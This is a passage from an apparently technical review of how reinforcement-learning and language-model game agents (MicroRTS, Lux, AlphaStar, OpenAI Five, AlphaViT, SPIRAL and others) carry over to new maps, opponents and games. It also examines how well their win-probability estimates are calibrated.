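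The agent with commands won 97 of 100 games against the flat agent. It also did significantly better against RAISocketAI, ObiBotKenobi and the Gym-µRTS network, but most of this gain did not come from adapting to the opponent. The strategist selected light units in nearly every game and made a consistent exception only against CoacAI. When the researchers gave the policy network one fixed combination per opponent, its results did not differ significantly from those with the strategist, and it scored 47% against RAISocketAI. However, they had chosen each combination by trying 18 against that same opponent, so the 47% does not measure performance against an unfamiliar opponent.

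The flat agent may have lost games more because it built the wrong units than because it controlled them badly. Against ObiBotKenobi it built mostly ranged units. The agent that takes commands scored 97% against that bot when told to build light units, but 11% when told to build ranged ones.

Leenders and colleagues also changed the command in the middle of games and recorded the wins and losses that followed:

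| Units requested | Against CoacAI | Against ObiBotKenobi |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 8–0 | 7–0 |
| Heavy | 0–8 | 4–2 |
| Ranged | 8–0 | 1–7 |

The games against CoacAI were identical up to the change, so the command alone turned eight wins into eight losses. Ranged units won every game against CoacAI and nearly always lost to ObiBotKenobi, although those two sets of games started from different positions. The samples are small, but the differences are large.

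Each agent was trained only once. The significance tests account for chance in the games but not for differences between training runs, which can be large, as in some of the repeated Ludii tests. Another flat agent might have learned to build light units. The experiment therefore shows that this agent with commands was better than this flat agent, but not how much of the gain would recur if the agents were trained again.

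### New maps in MicroRTS

Leenders and colleagues trained both agents on three 16 × 16 maps and tested them on one of these, so they have no results for their own agents on a new map. But while ranking the opponents, they tried the Gym-µRTS network, which had trained on only one of the maps, on the other two. It was the third-strongest opponent on its training map. The other two have the same size, units and rules, but the bases are in different places. The network lost every game on them, even against a bot that acts almost at random and won only 1% of its games overall. This resembles the collapse in brick tic-tac-toe, where AlphaZero always trained with the brick on one square. The result is not evidence about self-play values, because it concerns the policy and the network had trained against scripted bots.

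A new map can also change how strong the opponents are. CoacAI was above average on the map where Leenders and colleagues ran their tests, but it was one of the weaker bots on another of the three maps. As in Chess960, a win rate on a new map depends on how well both sides adapt to it.

Goodfriend trained his main network on five maps of up to 16 × 16 cells. On a 32 × 32 map with distant resources, it won less than 10% of its games before fine-tuning on that map and more than 90% afterward. Training on the first five maps therefore gave fine-tuning a useful start. Goodfriend suggests that fine-tuning was fast partly because the value network already made reasonable estimates. He did not measure these estimates, and the poor results before fine-tuning cast doubt on their accuracy on the new map.

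Fine-tuning did not produce a strong player on the largest map (64 × 64). RAISocketAI used a smaller network there to meet the time limit. Even after training on that map, it won 98% of its games against the simplest of four bots but none against the other three. Attacking early works well on the smaller maps, but the largest one seems to reward building up an army first. In later experiments without the time limit, Goodfriend moved a network from 16 × 16 maps to the 64 × 64 one and trained it there for over 100 million steps, but its win rate stayed below 20%. He suggests that the network had learned to gather resources and chase enemies over short distances but could not do so over long ones.

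More training can also make an agent worse in particular cases. Goodfriend trained a later agent to imitate scripted bots and then trained it further with PPO, which raised its overall win rate from 71% to 88%. But its win rate against a simple bot on one 16 × 16 map fell from 100% to 0%.

RAISocketAI won the 2023 MicroRTS competition, which ranked the entries on eight maps known in advance. The organisers also used four hidden maps, but Goodfriend discusses only the known ones. The agent uses one of seven networks, depending on the map and the speed of the computer. On an unfamiliar map between 17 and 32 cells long, it uses a general network that won about 40% of its games in Goodfriend's tests, so the competition win is not evidence of strong play on new maps of that size.

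The competition tested the whole agent, including its speed. On one 8 × 8 map, RAISocketAI won 98%, 100% and 100% of its games in three batches, then 5% and 28% in two others. Goodfriend thinks some of the competition's computers ran slowly. The agent gives no orders in a turn if it exceeds the time limit, so a good policy can lose because it runs too slowly.

### From 12 × 12 to 32 × 32 in Lux

In Lux, two teams of workers collect wood, coal and uranium, and build cities that need fuel to survive each night. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. In *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network by self-play to control all of a team's units. The same weights can run on maps of any size, as in the Ludii experiments.

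Training had three phases. In the first, the agent received rewards for progress, such as building cities. In the second, it received a reward only at the end of the game, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser. In the third, the reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discounting (γ = 1), so the value network's final target was the expected result, on the same scale as AlphaZero's. On 12 × 12 maps, the trained policy won over 90% of its games against Toad Brigade, which had won the Lux competition on Kaggle. A policy trained with only the first phase won about 50%, and one trained with only the last phase won about 0%.

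Chen and colleagues then used the policy on 32 × 32 maps without further training. Its workers still collected resources, fuelled their cities and even protected woods by placing cities around them. The researchers describe these skills from a self-play game and do not report a win rate, so it is unclear how well the policy played overall. After about a million games of fine-tuning on the larger maps (elsewhere the paper gives 1.8 million), the policy won 90% of its games against Toad Brigade. A policy trained from scratch on 32 × 32 maps won only 20% after 1.6 million games.

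The transferred policy had more experience in total because it had also trained on the small maps. But training on small maps takes less computing time, since the game runs 2.5 times as fast on a 12 × 12 map as on a 32 × 32 one, and each network update is five times as fast. The method worked well as a way to save computing time. The comparison does not show whether the policy trained from scratch would have caught up with longer training.

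Chen and colleagues also tried the 32 × 32 policy on larger maps without fine-tuning. On 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 maps, it still coordinated large numbers of units, sometimes more than a thousand per team. On a 128 × 128 map, it kept some of its skills, but units could hardly cross the map in 360 turns, so a strategy that relies on reaching the opponent would no longer work. Because the policy played only against itself, these games show which behaviour carried over, but not whether the policy could still beat other opponents.

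The value network is harder to transfer than these descriptions suggest. One of its inputs is the number of city tiles a team has, divided by 100. A 12 × 12 map has 144 cells, so this input never exceeded 1.44 in training, but it can reach about 10 on a 32 × 32 map. The policy network receives the same input, but it can choose a sensible action for a worker next to a forest from local information alone, while the value network has to consider the whole map to estimate who will win. Chen and colleagues could have tested how well the value network transfers by recording its estimates on 32 × 32 maps before fine-tuning and comparing them with the final results of the games.

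### New opponents in Generals.io

In Generals.io, players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's general, but see only the cells near their own territory. Straka and Schmid first trained a network to imitate people's moves in 16,320 games, then improved it by self-play against its three most recent predecessors. On the public server, it played 4,700 games against people and ranked among the top 25 players. It won about 10% of its games against the top five. It also won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, previously the strongest bot, and 96% against an older bot called Flobot.

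Neither bot took part in training, so both test the agent against unfamiliar opponents. The human players are a weaker test, because the agent began by imitating players like them. The results also depend on how the agent was trained. An earlier version, trained by self-play without shaped rewards or a pool of past opponents, attacked too often, and experienced players could fend it off. It won 69% of games against the network that only imitated people, but 28% against a version trained with shaped rewards.

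Every game takes place on a newly generated map, so the agent could not rely on fixed base positions as the Gym-µRTS network could. However, the training maps had the same mix of terrain as the public server's, with about 20% mountains and 9 to 11 castles. The researchers' software can change these settings and the map size, but the researchers report no tests with other values. In a few games, the agent got stuck in dead ends formed by mountains, which they attribute to its lack of look-ahead and difficulty judging distances. Maps with more mountains would probably have more dead ends, so testing the agent on them would be a simple way to check whether its play depends on familiar terrain.

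## StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are commercial games with professional players, and their best-known agents date from 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. Like the agents for MicroRTS, both choose actions from a policy network without search. The two projects also provide some evidence about evaluations. DeepMind tested which inputs AlphaStar's value network needs, and OpenAI announced its network's estimated chance of winning before public games.

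### AlphaStar and the league

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings. Players see only the areas near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, explains that AlphaStar deals with this by having a memory of earlier observations in its network, so it can take account of an enemy building it saw five minutes ago.

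AlphaStar's strength at StarCraft II comes from human data as well as self-play. It has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, far too many to find a good strategy by trying them at random, so the researchers first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. In later training, the agents lost reward for moving too far from the imitated policy, and in some games they gained reward for following a plan taken from a person's game. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without any human data had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used all the human data and 418 for the game's Very Easy bot.

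Self-play has a further problem in StarCraft II, where strategy A may beat B and B beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through such strategies and forget how to beat older ones. An agent trained this way averaged a 46% win rate against the past version it did worst against. Mixing in games against past versions raised that rate to 71%.

The full system used a league with three kinds of agent:

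- Main agents, one for each race, are the players that the researchers wanted to make strong. They play the current main agents and saved copies of every kind of agent.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents to find weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The exploiters sometimes restart from the imitation network, which keeps their strategies varied. The main agents choose many of their past opponents with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. For example, suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays the hardest opponent in 71% of these games and the easiest in 1%.

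Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. In the smaller experiments, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The researchers counted about three million groups of three players that included an exploiter and in which the first player beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 such groups consisted entirely of main agents. A main agent's results against one exploiter therefore predict its results against another poorly.

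### A value network that sees both sides

AlphaStar's main value output predicts the result of the game on AlphaZero's scale, without discounting. During training, it received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own. Winning and losing positions can look the same to a player who cannot see the opponent's army, so a value based on one side's view is a noisy measure of whether an action was good.

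Vinyals and colleagues tested whether agents play better when the value network sees the opponent's observations during training. They trained agents against ten fixed opponents on one map, with Protoss on both sides. The agent whose value network saw these observations won 82% of its games on average, compared with 22% for the agent without them. The policy network saw only its own side in both cases, so the difference came from better training. Vinyals and colleagues do not report how closely the value network's estimates matched game results.

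During a live game, the value network lacks half of its input. Filling the gap with zeros would give it a kind of position that it never met in training. A proper live estimate would average over everything the opponent might have:

V(o) = Σ P(h | o) · V(o, h)

Here o is what the player has observed, h is a possible hidden situation, and P(h | o) is the probability of h given o. Suppose the opponent has a small army in 70% of cases like this one, which gives the player a value of 0.6, and a large hidden army in the other 30%, which gives −0.8. The average is 0.18, an expected score of 59%. A network given both sides' information would output 80% or 10%, and neither is the right forecast for a player who can't tell which case holds. The average also depends on how often opponents hide large armies, so it could be wrong against new opponents even if V(o, h) were perfect.

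### AlphaStar's maps and opponents

The researchers tested AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official server, using version 4.9.3 of the game. The final agents played 30 games with each race and reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server.

None of the maps were new to AlphaStar. Blizzard, the game's publisher, had changed the set of ranked maps a few weeks earlier, and instead of retraining, the researchers used the four maps that remained from the old set (Cyber Forest, Kairos Junction, King's Cove and New Repugnancy). DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar had played on the same maps and under the same conditions as people. This is a fair description of the competition, since people may also limit themselves to four maps, but the result does not show how AlphaStar would play on a new map.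 The effect of a new game version is also unknown. The human games came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, but the paper does not give the version used in the league.

Anonymity also kept opponents from studying AlphaStar and returning with a plan against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure how well people could exploit it over repeated games. They tested the main agents against 17 held-out strategies, such as attacking early with cannons or building flying units early, and the agents improved against them during training. But the networks playing these strategies were trained with similar methods and human data, so a person might still find a more unusual strategy.

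The best-known loss came from an earlier version. In December 2018, AlphaStar won all ten games against the professionals Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch, playing on a single map and without having to move a camera to see details. A prototype that had to move a camera then lost a game to MaNa. The paper does not describe his play, so readers cannot tell whether the loss was due to unfamiliar tactics, the new camera or both.

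### Carrying OpenAI Five's weights forward

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero, chosen before the game, with its own abilities. OpenAI trained its agent with PPO from June 2018 to April 2019, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones, and used no human games.

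During those ten months, the researchers enlarged the network and gave it new inputs and actions, while Valve, the game's publisher, released new versions. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the researchers converted the old weights to fit the new network, a procedure they call surgery.

The aim of surgery is for the new network to behave exactly like the old one at first. Suppose two units in a layer output 3 and 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 0.2 and 0.4 and adds the results, giving 2.6. The researchers could add a third unit with random incoming weights and an outgoing weight of zero. Whatever the new unit outputs, the next layer still receives 2.6, and training can then move the zero to a useful value. For a new input, the weight matrix W becomes

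Ŵ = [W 0]

so the network ignores the input until training changes the zeros. Soemers and colleagues used the same device for Squava's swap channel. It does not work for every change. When the researchers doubled the size of the network's memory, they had to use small random weights, which kept its behaviour only approximately the same.

A change to the game itself is harder, because the old behaviour may no longer be right. Where possible, the researchers introduced such changes in a few training games at first and slowly increased the share to 100%. But they once gave the network control of buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero, in all games at once. The network used buyback badly, began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it, and became weaker overall.

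When Dota 2 was updated, the researchers found that the old policy usually played the new version well enough to adapt smoothly. They moved to version 7.21d eight days before the match with the world champions, OG, and the policy won both games. The old weights were therefore a very useful starting point for further training. But the paper does not report win rates from just before and just after each update, so it does not measure zero-shot transfer. Most of the game also stayed the same from one version to the next.

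Reusing old weights may also have limited the agent's strength. After the OG match, the researchers trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. It took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues note that the older agent had levelled off at a lower strength. This looks like negative transfer, but Rerun also benefited from ten months of lessons about training settings, which could explain some of its advantage. Two months of retraining would also not have fitted into the eight days before the OG match.

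OpenAI (2019) also reports that the final agent won 99.9% of its games against the version from August 2018. Both played on the newest version of Dota 2, on which the older agent had never trained. The changes to the game may therefore explain part of the gap, but their effect can't be separated from that of longer training using the win rate alone.

### Seventeen heroes out of 117

OpenAI Five's final version could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its opponents had to choose from the same 17. Those 17 heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two teams. All 117 would allow about 2.2 × 10¹⁶, or 4.6 billion times as many. The researchers also left out a few items that let a player control several units.

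OpenAI tried to enlarge the hero pool after August 2018. Several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes brought the new ones to about the level of the top 5% of players, but they were not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI had not investigated the cause, but suggested that the network might be too small, or that new heroes need more time to catch up when every opponent has mastered the old ones. The pool shrank from 18 heroes to 17 when OpenAI removed Lich because version 7.20 had greatly changed his abilities.

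Berner and colleagues also trained small agents from scratch with hero pools of different sizes and found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. The comparison covered only early training, and all the test games used the same five heroes. It therefore shows that extra heroes did little harm to play with those five, but not how well the agents played the other 75. OpenAI reports no tests with heroes that were left out of training.

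OpenAI Five could play on a team with people without further training, even though it had always played alongside copies of itself. OpenAI had expected this to need special training. Its evidence that the mixed teams worked is an exhibition game and the players' comments, and it gives no win rates.

### Public play

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Human teams quit 3,140 of the games it won, some right after the heroes were chosen. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

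Of the 3,193 teams, 29 beat OpenAI Five at least once, and GamesBeat reports that one team accounted for ten of the 42 losses. That team may have found a weakness it could use repeatedly, or it may just have been very good. Either way, OpenAI Five's chance of beating that team was probably well below 99%, so the average win rate would have been a bad forecast for their games.

### The announced win probabilities

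OpenAI Five's value network learned to predict shaped rewards, as in Gym-µRTS, so in June 2018 the researchers added a separate output for the chance of winning. This output was trained on game segments of about 30 seconds. The target for a game's last segment was the result, 1 or 0, and the target for each earlier segment was the network's own prediction at the end of that segment, so information about results spread backwards from the end of the game over many training games. Berner and colleagues describe the trained output as having "a degree of calibration and accuracy" but give no figures for either.

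OpenAI also used this output to choose heroes, searching for the picks with the highest predicted chance of winning. On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team that included four current or former professionals. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for OpenAI Five. OpenAI (2018) reports the predictions for the first frame of each game.

| Game | Predicted chance of winning | Result |
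|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Won |
| 2 | 76.2% | Won |
| 3, heroes chosen by the audience | 2.9% | Lost |

During the third game the prediction rose as high as 17% before OpenAI Five lost. The paper also reports predictions from the first game against OG in 2019. The prediction was 52.8% early in hero selection and rose to 65.1% after OG's first choice, which the network rated as a mistake. It reached 95% about 18 minutes into the game, and OpenAI Five won.

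All of these forecasts favoured the side that won, but this is very weak evidence that they were well calibrated. If the three probabilities from August 2018 were exactly right, the favourite would win all three games 0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971 ≈ 70% of the time. If the favourite's true chances were only 80%, 60% and 80%, every forecast was far too confident, yet the favourite would still win all three games 38% of the time. The results are therefore less than twice as likely with accurate forecasts as with these overconfident ones. They would be even more likely if the favourite's true chance were 100% in every game. OpenAI would have needed about 450 games with forecasts of 95% to estimate the win rate for such forecasts to within two percentage points.

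The well-known forecasts also cover only some of the games. Four days after the August match, OpenAI Five lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team, after choosing heroes in the same way. The paper lists those results without forecasts. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes two more losses to top players later that month. It claims that the agent kept "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, but gives no number to check. The rules had also changed before these two games. Each team now had one vulnerable courier to deliver items, instead of an invulnerable one for each hero, and OpenAI had trained the agent with it for only six days. OpenAI did not think that the change caused the losses.

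Choosing heroes by predicted win probability adds a bias. The network overestimates some line-ups and underestimates others, and a search for the highest prediction tends to pick overestimated ones. The forecast for the chosen line-up will therefore be too high on average, even if the forecasts for random line-ups are perfectly calibrated.

More fundamentally, the 95% forecast, like any self-play value, was for a game between copies of the agent. Human observers had thought the same line-ups were about even. People can play a hero better or worse than the agent does. For instance, the network rated Earthshaker poorly because the agent struggled with one of his abilities, but a team of professionals might use him well. The first frame also contains no information about the opponents' skill. Before any heroes were chosen, the network gave the team on the favoured side of the map a 53% or 54%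 chance of winning, but OpenAI Five went on to win over 99% of its public games. Part of that gap arose because the human teams chose heroes badly, but much of it probably comes from the difference in skill, as in AlphaZero's shogi match with Elmo.

The researchers found that the predictions were not peculiar to one network, because as Rerun trained, its forecasts for the first OG game came to match the original agent's. However, both networks learned from self-play with the same rules and heroes, so they could share the same errors. The public games would have been a much better test because they provided thousands of results against varied opponents, but Berner and colleagues do not compare forecasts with results for those games.

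### Later tests on new maps and versions

The results on new StarCraft II maps are clearer for a smaller agent than for AlphaStar. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that trained only on the map Abyssal Reef and then played on two others without further training. Against the built-in bot called Harder, it won 87% of games on the training map and 77% and 82% on the new ones. Against the stronger Elite bot, it won 31%, 22% and 30%. Over all five opponents, the average drop was 4.6 percentage points. Each win rate comes from 100 games, so any single drop could be due to chance, but the win rate fell in eight of the ten comparisons. The agent's performance fell much less than that of the Gym-µRTS network, which lost every game on new maps. The researchers had designed the agent's inputs and ready-made sequences of actions by hand,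 partly so that they would work in different settings, which may explain why so much of its skill carried over.

Tests of other changes are less informative:

- *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents to collect minerals with two soldiers and then gave them five. The best run of one design coped better than the others, but its researchers call for more work before drawing conclusions.
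- *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for StarCraft by Abstract Forward Models and Transfer Learning* (2019) covers all three races, several maps and the original StarCraft. The researchers designed and trained separate agents for the races and trained again on the other maps, so the success belongs to the method and not to one set of weights.
- *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that a league-trained agent kept improving against built-in bots that it had never met in training. This is a test of new opponents only.

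More recent work has partly moved to language models. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) offers a benchmark for them that supports all three races and any map, so it could be used to test transfer properly. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) comes closer to evaluation. Its model, StarWM, predicts what a player will observe a few seconds after an action. Without retraining, it did better than the alternatives on most measures on an unfamiliar map and against a different opponent. The main exception was a measure of the enemy's side, much of which is hidden from the player. However, StarWM doesn't predict the winner, and its accuracy may still have fallen a lot on the new map even though it beat other models there.

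Researchers have trained many Dota 2 win predictors on human matches. *Beyond the Meta* (2023) cites one that was right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how far the game had progressed. It also warns that such models may stop being valid when an update changes the game. *Win Prediction in Esports* (2017) notes that earlier studies had used matches from before and after major updates. If researchers hold out a random sample of such matches for testing, the test covers the same game versions as the training data, so the measured accuracy could be far higher than the model's accuracy on the next version.

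## Networks trained on several games

In the Ludii experiments, each network learned one game before playing another, and most transfers between different games failed. A network that learns several games at once might form more general judgements, because training most strongly reinforces features that help in all of them. To test this, researchers have to leave a game out of training and measure how well the network plays it or evaluates its positions, since strong results in the training games don't show that its judgements carry over to a new one.

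### Three games in one network

*AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2024) trained one network to play Connect Four, Gomoku and Othello. AlphaViT keeps AlphaZero's training loop and search but uses a vision transformer, a type of network first built to classify images. A transformer processes a list of vectors, called tokens, and each token can take in information from all the others. The list can have any length, so the same weights work on boards of different sizes.

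A convolutional layer turns the patch of board around each point into one token. The program adds a learned vector that marks where the point is, and rescales the grid of these vectors to fit the board. Three more tokens join the list:

- The value token gathers information from the others as it passes through the layers. A small network then converts it into the value v, between −1 and 1.
- The game token identifies the game.
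- The pass token produces the probability of passing, which only Othello allows.

An 8 × 8 Othello position has 64 + 3 = 67 tokens. Another small network, which uses the same weights for every point, scores each possible move, and the program converts the scores into probabilities.

Training ran for 1,000 rounds, with 30 self-play games per round in Connect Four and 10 in each of the other games. The program stored each game's positions separately and updated the network on a batch from each store in turn. Fujita trained the comparison AlphaZero networks on the same small scale, so they had far less training than DeepMind's. The table gives Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a row. AlphaZero trained on the board in each row, while both versions of AlphaViT trained only on the larger boards.

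| Board | AlphaZero | AlphaViT, one game | AlphaViT, three games | Plain tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, 7 × 6 | 2114 | 1846 | 1950 | 1516 |
| Gomoku, 9 × 9 | 2038 | 1966 | 2024 | 1161 |
| Othello, 8 × 8 | 1996 | 2017 | 1910 | 1373 |
| Connect Four, 5 × 4 | 1769 | 1517 | 1402 | 1563 |
| Gomoku, 6 × 6 | 1807 | 1645 | 1656 | 1680 |
| Othello, 6 × 6 | 2034 | 1819 | 1090 | 1579 |

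On the training boards, the three-game network came close to AlphaZero. It trailed by 164 rating points in Connect Four, which corresponds to an expected score of 28%, and by 14 points in Gomoku, which corresponds to 48%. Learning three games did little harm, and with longer training it helped in Gomoku. The one-game Gomoku networks became weaker after about 1,000 rounds, possibly because of overfitting, while the three-game networks did not. Late in a longer run with deeper networks, the three-game version had an average rating of 1947 in Gomoku, compared with 1804 for the one-game version.

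The benefit did not extend to new board sizes. Fujita also tested two related designs, AlphaViD and AlphaVDA, which use a second transformer stage to choose moves. Across the three designs and three small boards, the three-game version rated lower than the one-game version in eight of nine comparisons, and only 11 points higher in the ninth.

The drop was largest in 6 × 6 Othello, where the three-game AlphaViT was much weaker than the plain tree search. This may be because the network learned to recognise a game partly by its board size, which was different for each game in training. A 6 × 6 board is closer in size to Connect Four's board than to the normal Othello board. Training each game on several board sizes would test this explanation.

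Fujita found that networks did better when moved to smaller boards than to larger ones, the opposite of the result in the Ludii experiments. The network trained only on 8 × 8 Othello was rated 215 points below AlphaZero on the 6 × 6 board, while the network trained only on 6 × 6 Othello was rated 514 points below it on the 8 × 8 board. Connect Four and Gomoku showed the same pattern. These results support the suspicion that weak opponents on large boards had inflated the Ludii scores.

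Small boards were still useful for pre-training. Fujita trained networks for 200 rounds on a small board, then trained them further on the larger board and compared them with networks trained only on the larger board, from random weights. The pre-trained networks did better throughout training in Gomoku. They also did better in Othello, mostly in the early rounds, but gained little or nothing in Connect Four. The extra 200 rounds could explain an early lead, but probably not one that lasts for thousands of rounds.

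### Why a game token cannot describe a new game

The journal version, also titled *AlphaViT* (Fujita, 2025), defines the game token as a fixed vector with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. For example, Connect Four could be (1, 0, 0, 0, …), Gomoku (0, 1, 0, 0, …) and Othello (0, 0, 1, 0, …). The vector has unused places, so a researcher can easily add a fourth game and train the network on it. But the token contains no information about a game's rules.

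Suppose someone wants to use the trained network for misère Gomoku, in which five in a row loses. If they use the Gomoku token, the network receives the same input as in ordinary Gomoku and returns the same value, which is wrong in the same way as a Hex value in misère Hex. If they use (0, 0, 0, 1, …), the network receives a token that never appeared in training and that it cannot connect to the new rule. The search would still apply the right rules, but the network would have no basis for evaluating unfinished games.

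Fujita tested the network only on the three training games and versions of them with smaller boards, always with search. The results therefore show that one set of weights can support good play in three games, but not that its evaluations carry over to a fourth.

### Learning values from game engines

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes MAV, a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters that outputs its values directly. MAV has the architecture of Google's Gemini language models but learned only from games written as text. It covers chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Each input contains the name of the game, a position and the number of moves to list. The model outputs the best legal moves with a value for each, and can also write out the position after a move.

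MAV did not learn its values from self-play. Schultz and colleagues took them from existing game engines. For chess and Chess960, they used Stockfish's score c, in hundredths of a pawn, and converted it to a winning percentage with a formula from the chess site Lichess, which simplifies to

W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

A one-pawn advantage becomes a win percentage of 59%, and a three-pawn advantage becomes 75%. The researchers divided the percentages into 64 ranges, and the model assigns a probability to each range. In one position, the model put nearly all the probability for a quiet rook move on values of about 40% to 45%. For a risky bishop sacrifice, it spread the probability across low, middle and high values.

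That spread describes uncertainty about the engine's score, not about the result of a game between particular players.

Schultz and colleagues tested the values mainly through play. The model's estimated chess rating was 2923 when it chose moves by the average of each distribution and 2875 when it used the most probable range. Adding a tree search with 2,000 simulations raised the rating to 3209, so the values were good enough to guide strong play.

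The researchers also tested MAV on random chess boards of a kind that never occurs in normal games. It chose a legal move 99.6% of the time and wrote the next position correctly at the same rate. As with the chess transformer that Mészáros and colleagues tested, following the rules on these boards does not imply that MAV evaluates them well.

All four games used to test MAV were also in its training data. An earlier chess transformer was rated three points above MAV in ordinary chess but 70 points below it in Chess960, where its expected score against MAV would be 40%. Schultz and colleagues suggest that MAV's training on Chess960 may explain the difference, but the two models also differ in other ways that could have contributed.

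### Self-play between language models

A language model trained on ordinary text can read the rules of a new game, which removes the limitation of a game token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained such models by self-play at tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny poker game with three cards) and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. At the end it receives a reward R of 1, 0 or −1 for each side. Training then uses

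A = R − b(G, p)

where b(G, p) is a running average of the results of player p in game G. Text from games with a positive A becomes more probable, and text from games with a negative A less probable. If the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged 0.2, a win gives A = 0.8 and a loss gives −1.2.

SPIRAL keeps one average, b, for each player in each game. This average partly replaces the value network used in other systems, but it is the same for every position. Three two-player games need only six averages, and a fourth game would need new ones. SPIRAL can therefore transfer reasoning skills, but it has no learned evaluation of positions to transfer.

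A hand of Kuhn poker shows the difference. A player facing a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and win or lose two. If the chance of winning is p, calling is worth

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

so it beats folding only if p is above 1/4. With the lowest card, p is 0 and the player should fold. In one of the examples that Liu and colleagues print, the model makes this calculation in words. The method works in any game with known stakes, but the answer is only as good as the estimate of p. A model could learn the method from poker and still estimate p badly in a new game.

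Liu and colleagues tested their models on games that were not used in training. The table gives win rates in three of these games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The middle column shows results for an instruction-tuned model, which was trained to follow requests but without SPIRAL's self-play.

| Unseen game | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | Base model after self-play on three games |
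|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Self-play greatly improved the base model, but the instruction-tuned model did nearly as well. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to follow the rules and answer in the required format. The self-play model's lead of 2 to 9 percentage points over the instruction-tuned model is a better guide to what self-play added, although the two models also differ in other ways.

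Measured transfer also depends on the opponent. Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the three games and had the models play each other at Pig Dice, in which players decide when to stop rolling a die. The poker model won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation model 1.1%, which the researchers take as a sign that poker teaches reasoning about probability. But against Gemini, the two models won 98.8% and 98.6%, so the gap in the first test may reflect how these particular models play against each other.

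The evidence for transfer outside games is stronger. After self-play on three games, one base model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%, so the other two games added little. Imitating 25,000 games played by a larger model raised it to 39.7%. A model that had already trained extensively on reasoning problems improved only from 60.4% to 61.8%, so self-play may partly bring out skills that other training also develops. These benchmarks measure problem solving, so a model could do well on them and still estimate poorly who is winning a game.

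*Stratagem* (2026), a successor to SPIRAL, argues that rewarding only wins can teach rules of thumb such as "King beats Queen", which are useless in other games. It gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning is more general, and tests the trained model on mathematics, general reasoning and programming. *GameSmith* (2026) instead synthesises more games for self-play. With many such games, researchers could easily hold some out and test a model's evaluations on them.

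### General models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported results for OpenAI's latest model on games that are not public (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It used two harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to the games and manage its memory.

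| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare different companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The 7.8% should be compared with 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

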